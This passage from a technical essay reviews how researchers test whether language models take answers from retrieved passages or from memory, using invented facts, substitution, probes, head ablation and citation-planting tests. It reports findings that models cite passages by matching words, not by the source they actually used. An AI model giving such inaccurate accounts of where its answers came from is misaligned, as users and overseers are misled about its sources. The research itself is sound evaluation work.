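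| Year, with a century of equally likely dates | 0.01 | 4.61 |

A yes/no question about an invented person can hide much of a passage's effect, because the model may guess the answer without the passage. Names cause this problem more often than one might expect. SeedRG replaced the singer Jānis Strazdiņš with Raimonds Bērziņš, which still sounds Latvian. It did better when it replaced "Italian-Scottish", an answer describing a band's lead singer, with "Galician-Welsh". The tester should prefer answers with many plausible alternatives, such as names and exact dates, and measure the closed-book probability of each one. She should report any yes/no questions separately.

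### Reading a passage and preferring it to memory

High scores on invented facts show that a model can find an answer in a passage and repeat it. They don't show that it does so when it already has its own answer, because the test is designed to exclude that case.

In a second task in Gu and colleagues' study, models had to reach a target page by clicking links. With real names, when GPT-5-mini saw only the links, 48% of its reasoning steps mentioned at least one entity that had not appeared on any page it had visited. The rate was still 35% when it could also read the pages. With invented names, it was zero. The model was relying partly on memory even when it could read the pages, and a test with only invented names would have missed this.

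An unfamiliar name may also signal that memory will not help, leading the model to attend to the passage more closely than it would to one about Berlin. In that case, a test with invented facts overstates how much the model relies on passages about familiar subjects. Basmov and colleagues' hypothetical sentences show that familiarity can change a model's answer when the text is otherwise identical, but they do not measure how much attention the model paid.

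Substitution keeps the familiar name and the stored answer, so it can show whether the model follows the passage or its memory, but the contradiction itself can change the answer. Using the same sentence patterns for invented and familiar names helps to interpret failures. If a model follows a passage about an invented city but rejects the same sentence about Berlin, it can read the sentence, and the failure comes from the conflict or the strangeness of the claim. If it fails on both, it has a reading problem, and the failure on Berlin should not count as evidence that it relied on memory.

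The choice also depends on what the system will do. The invented test closely resembles the work of a model that answers employees' questions from a staff handbook, since most of the facts there will be new to it. But a model that answers questions about famous people and places will usually have an answer already, so its score on the Zogloxians is a poor guide to whether it uses the page it cites.

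## What an edited passage reveals about an unedited one

A substitution test shows what the model does when the passage contradicts its memory. On familiar subjects, though, most retrieved passages agree with the model's memory, and the tester usually wants to know whether the model took "Berlin" from the original passage when both sources gave that answer.

The table shows four simplified ways in which a model could work.

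| How the model works | Source of "Berlin" with the original passage | Answer when the passage says Hamburg | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the passage | Passage | Hamburg | Contextual |
| Recalls an answer, then defers to the passage if they differ | Memory | Hamburg | Contextual |
| Copies the passage unless its claim looks wrong | Passage | Berlin | Parametric |
| Always answers from memory | Memory | Berlin | Parametric |

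Either label can occur with either source. The label identifies the source only if the model works the same way whether or not the passage agrees with its memory, as it does in the top and bottom rows.

Even without that assumption, if the model answers "Hamburg", we can still conclude, more narrowly, that the passage can change its answer to this question. That is often all a user needs to know. Someone who corrects a wrong date in a company document wants the model to report the new date, and may not care where it would have got the old one.

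A parametric label doesn't prove that the model's citation of the original passage was unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues propose that if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the cited document should make the model either change its statement or reach it another way, such as from memory. A model that used the original passage and relied on memory only after the edit would meet this condition.

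### An assumption that would justify the inference

The inference holds if the effects of the passage and memory add together. Let m be the log-odds of "Berlin" over "Hamburg" from memory alone, and c the amount by which a passage shifts them towards the city it names. The log-odds are then m + c with the original passage, which names Berlin, and m − c with the edited one, which names Hamburg. If the model answers "Hamburg" when given the edited passage, c must be larger than m, so the original passage supplied more than half of the support for "Berlin".

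A contextual answer shows that the passage supplied more than half of the combined support, but possibly only slightly more. In the earlier invented example, the model preferred "Berlin" by 6.80 nats with no passage and "Hamburg" by 0.69 nats with the edited passage. The passage's contribution, c, is therefore 7.49 nats, or 52% of the combined support of 14.29, so memory contributed almost as much. Likewise, an answer can be parametric even if the passage supplied 45% of the support.

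A tester with access to probabilities can check the assumption. In this example, it predicts log-odds of 14.29 with the original passage, which puts the probability of "Hamburg" below one in a million. If she finds about 6.80 instead, the passage added nothing to the preference the model already had from memory, and the result from the edited passage doesn't carry over to the original. Agreement with the prediction would be weaker evidence, because repeated mentions of Berlin may make every other city less probable even if the model ignores the statement about the capital.

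Making the edit smaller doesn't remove the need to assume that the model uses the edited and unedited passages in the same way, because a date that is wrong by one year still conflicts with the date the model remembers. If the date isn't changed at all, the passage and the model's memory give the same answer, so the test can't show which one the model used.

### What the model knew and what it did

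Abbas and colleagues tested how much substitution results depend on what the model knows. They split the decided claims from Qwen2.5-7B by whether the model could produce the original value without any passages.

| Without passages, the model | Kept the original value | Gave the substituted value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| could produce the value | 29 | 191 | 220 |
| could not produce it | 6 | 199 | 205 |

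These are the counts behind the rates of 13.2% and 2.9% given earlier. The model followed the passage for 191 of the 220 values it knew, or 87%, so a closed-book answer poorly predicts what the model does when the passage contradicts it. For the six claims in the lower row, the model oddly repeated a value that it had failed to produce on its own. Perhaps the rest of the passage helped it recall the value, or the program found the value inside a longer string, an error that affected some of the labels.

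Their uncertainty-based detector had an AUROC of 0.776 over all the claims. Under the same division, it was 0.651 among those the model knew and 0.812 among those it didn't. The last figure rests on only six parametric claims. Its standard error is about 0.11 by a standard approximation, so the gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

The three figures together give stronger evidence. About half of the 13,650 possible pairs of one parametric and one contextual claim combine a value the model knew with one it didn't. To reach 0.776 overall, the detector must have ranked about 87% of those mixed pairs correctly, compared with 65% of the pairs in which the model knew both values. A rule that simply flagged every value the model could produce unaided would score 0.67.

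Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal measures what the model knew rather than what it used. On unedited passages, the detector would therefore tend to flag familiar facts as coming from memory, even if the model had read them in the passage.

In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, by contrast, knowledge hardly affected how often most models followed a single false sentence. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer on the least-viewed and most-viewed thirds of the 450 questions, when it saw the false sentence from the start and when it had already answered the question in an earlier turn.

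| Model | At once, least viewed | At once, most viewed | After answering, least viewed | After answering, most viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

Page views measure knowledge only roughly, which might explain why the first two columns are so similar. Jeripity Venkata also compared questions each model had got right without the sentence to those it had got wrong, which is much closer to what Abbas and colleagues did. The prompt in this comparison included the model's earlier answer. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.2% of the time when it had been right and 98.3% when it had been wrong. The gap was also small for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and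 was clear only for Llama, at 56.6% against 83.0%.

A better explanation is that the models rarely resisted the false answer, so knowledge could make little difference. Claude and GPT-5.5 each adopted it for all but two of the 150 most-viewed subjects. The studies also used different models, passages and edited values. Jeripity Venkata used one blunt sentence, while Abbas and colleagues edited one value in five retrieved passages, whose other details could still point the model to the original. The edited values were numbers in one study and mostly names in the other. Neither study varied these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each one matters.

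Jeripity Venkata explains such disagreements by dividing conflicts into three regimes. When a model is simply given a document, its answer depends mainly on the document's quality. When the document competes with the model's own answer, the result depends mostly on how certain the model is of that answer. When the instructions name the source to trust, the model follows them. The experiment by Abbas and colleagues seems to belong to the first regime, yet the model's prior knowledge still mattered. Either the boundary between regimes is less sharp than he suggests, or retrieved passages lead the model to draw on its memory without being prompted to.

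A substitution result describes one model in one situation, as the last two columns of the table show. None of the three regimes covers the different situation where the passage agrees with the model's memory.

### A classifier for the agreeing case

Another approach uses the unedited passage and examines the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. If these numbers differ between reading an answer and recalling one, a classifier might learn to tell which of the two produced an ordinary answer. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* tests this with the probe described earlier, on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

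Brink, Boer and Ulmer avoided conflicts between passage and memory in training, because they think labels from such conflicts confuse the source of an answer with how a model resolves the conflict. They gave the model only one possible source for each answer. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages, chose up to three names from each passage and tested whether the model could supply each name from memory.

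If the model could supply the name without the passage, the researchers had GPT-4o mini remove every mention of it from the passage, so that the answer had to come from memory. If the model could not, they left the name in, so that the answer had to come from the passage. They also removed a different name from these passages, because otherwise the probe might have learned to detect that something was missing. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with the name.

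The probe applies a linear rule to the combined hidden states from all layers at the first token of the answer. On new passages built the same way, it reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.92. On questions from two other datasets, again with only one usable source, its accuracy ranged from 92% to over 99%.

The probe also worked to some extent on conflicts, which is the best evidence here that a model works similarly with and without one. Brink, Boer and Ulmer applied it to false statements and labelled each answer by the value the model gave. It reached F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe trained on conflicts. A probe trained without conflicts should have failed if reading looked entirely different inside the model during a conflict. But the scores were well below those for single sources, and Mistral's was only 0.37 for facts about companies.

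The probe was not trained on cases where the passage agrees with what the model already knows, and the earlier figure of 87.1% contextual answers comes from these cases. The researchers take that figure as evidence that the models tend to use the passage when either source would give the answer. It does show that the probe isn't merely detecting whether the model knows the fact, because the model knew all of these facts.

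But these labels are unchecked, and the probe has only two to choose from. The probe is linear, so we can think of reading as raising its score by some amount r and recall as lowering it by s. If the model does both, the probe labels the answer contextual whenever r is larger than s. Training makes r and s large enough to identify answers that were only read or only recalled, but it doesn't force their relative sizes to match how much each source contributed. The 87.1% could therefore mean that the model got most of the answers from the passage alone, or that it both read and recalled them and reading changed the score more.

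Whether the answer's words appear in the passage also affects the label, but that probably doesn't explain the result alone. When an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer, the probe was wrong for about 28% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, far below 87.1%. The comparison is loose because the researchers don't name the model behind the 87.1% and didn't confirm that the passages containing the answer were really unrelated.

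The probe's labels also predicted mistakes. When a model needed its memory but the probe indicated that it had relied on an irrelevant passage, the risk of a wrong answer rose by up to about 70%. When it needed the passage but seemed to rely on memory, the risk rose by about 30%. The probe therefore detects something that matters to the answer, but in these tests too, only one source could supply the right answer.

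When the passage agrees with the answer the model gives without it, a tester could partly check the probe by replacing a name in the passage with an alias. If a model always writes "Saint Peter" without a passage but writes "Simon Peter" when the passage uses that name, it took at least the wording from the passage, and the tester can see whether the probe labels that answer contextual. The check is only partial because the model may have recalled the person and taken only the name from the passage.

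### Switching off reading or recall

Researchers have also tried to find which parts of a model copy from the context and which recall facts. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) examined attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between positions in the text. They estimated each head's contribution to an answer by tracing the answer's score back through the network.

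They made this estimate in two settings. In one, the model repeated a false answer from an edited passage, and in the other, it answered a question correctly without a passage. They subtracted each head's average contribution in the second setting from its average in the first. They labeled the 100 heads with the highest differences "in-context" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric". These 200 heads are roughly a quarter of the total.

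Switching off 100 in-context heads badly damaged answers based on a passage, and switching off 100 parametric heads badly damaged answers given without one. Switching off random heads made almost no difference. Switching off the same two groups also affected performance on a second dataset that the researchers had not used to find them.

Removing the parametric heads while the model has a true passage does not settle the agreeing case. Kahardipraja and colleagues did this and found little change in the answers. But a model that knows the fact could have been using its memory before the heads were removed and the passage afterward. This is masking in reverse, with the passage as the backup.

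With the in-context heads removed, the models gave fewer correct answers to questions with true passages. But they also gave fewer correct answers without a passage, probably because these heads help them interpret the question as well as the context. Some of the drop with passages may therefore come from worse recall. The results also combine questions the models could answer without a passage and questions they could not, and a drop is expected on the latter.

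Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) achieved a cleaner separation in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*. A model converts its hidden state into scores for every possible token, but some directions in that state barely affect the scores. The researchers took the 5% of directions with the least effect, known as the "dark space", and shuffled that part of the hidden states between prompt positions over four consecutive layers. They then checked whether the model still assigned a higher probability to the false answer in an edited passage than to the true one.

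Shuffling a set of directions in Qwen3-8B cut the share of NQ-Swap questions on which it gave the edited passage's answer from 88% to 22%. Its accuracy on yes/no factual questions with no passage fell by at most two percentage points. As a check for general damage, disrupting a different set of directions enough to harm ordinary text prediction by the same amount reduced the share only to 81%. Passage use and factual recall separated less clearly in Llama 3.1 8B, where the share fell from 83% to 65%.

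This intervention disrupts reading and mostly spares recall, but the tester can't use it to determine whether "Berlin" came from the passage or from memory. If she disrupts reading while the model has the original passage, the model can still recall "Berlin". The less an intervention affects recall, the more completely recall can hide the disruption to reading. Switching off reading and recall in turn would show that either one is enough to produce the answer, but not which one the model was using.

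Kuleshova and colleagues also propose a measurement that doesn't disturb the model. They score reliance on the context by the fraction of a hidden state's length that lies in the dark space, which a tester could compute for an unedited answer in a single run. But they evaluated this score, combined with one for recall, by how well it detected statements that a source did not support. If the model recalls a correct answer and the passage agrees with it, the answer is supported and doesn't count as an error. Good performance on their test therefore doesn't show that the score can identify such answers.

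An answer may not have a single source. Brink, Boer and Ulmer cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues which found that knowledge from the context and from memory travels through largely separate circuits, and that the two signals coexist without one directly suppressing the other. If that also happens when the passage and the model's memory agree, both may contribute to the same word, and it would be wrong to label the answer as coming from only one of them.

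### Moving a citation while the answer stays true

The planting test avoids contradicting the model's memory by adding true words to a passage. Wallat and colleagues devised it to find out whether a model cites the passage it used. They gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter Cohere model trained to write cited answers, questions from Natural Questions with five retrieved passages each. They then copied a few words from one of its cited statements to the end of another passage and asked again. If the model now cited that passage for the same statement, they took this as a sign that it had matched words instead of reporting its source.

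Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had cited it for something else, and 12% when the passage was random. These percentages include only cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. Counting all cases would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control in which they removed only the planted words. In one example, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

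The table gives the results when they planted the words in a relevant passage that the model had not cited.

| Question set | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The control rate for this version is always zero. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and with greedy decoding the model must repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that statement. The control therefore didn't lower these rates and can't explain why they are so far below 57%. The models and prompts differ, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those where the statement had changed. They also allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage had to replace the original source to be cited. Command R+ could cite several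 passages for the same words, which made it easier for a planted passage to gain a citation.

The control matters more when the answer already cites the altered passage for another sentence. When the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the answer, Qwen cited the altered passage between 79% and 90% of the time after planting. This is not evidence of word matching, because the rate was 100% without the planted words, since the researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the statement in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points, although three of the four samples were small.

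Even when a citation moves, the reason is uncertain. The prompt told Qwen to answer using only the numbered passages, and the planting put the claim's words in the second passage, so Qwen may have cited it to follow the instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and have not checked a sample by hand to see how often it applies. The planted words also always came at the end of the passage, so a preference for text in that position could have affected the result. The low rate on RAGTruth, which uses web pages and has longer answers, shows that a rate from one collection may not apply to another.

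The planting test shows how the model cites, not how it gets its answer. The model named Heath Ledger both times, and it could have read his name in the article or remembered it. A moved citation shows that citations don't reliably identify the source of an answer, but the model may still have read the answer in the article and then cited the wrong passage. Abbas and colleagues mention a 2026 study by van Dort and Heuss, who found that an eight-billion-parameter model chooses citations by shallow rules, in parallel with writing the answer. If the two processes are that separate, we can learn little about how the model answers from how it cites.

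A citation that stays the same after the edit doesn't show whether the model used the cited passage, either. A model that recalls Ledger's role and then looks for the passage that best supports it would keep citing the article about him, whatever words the tester adds to the cartoon.
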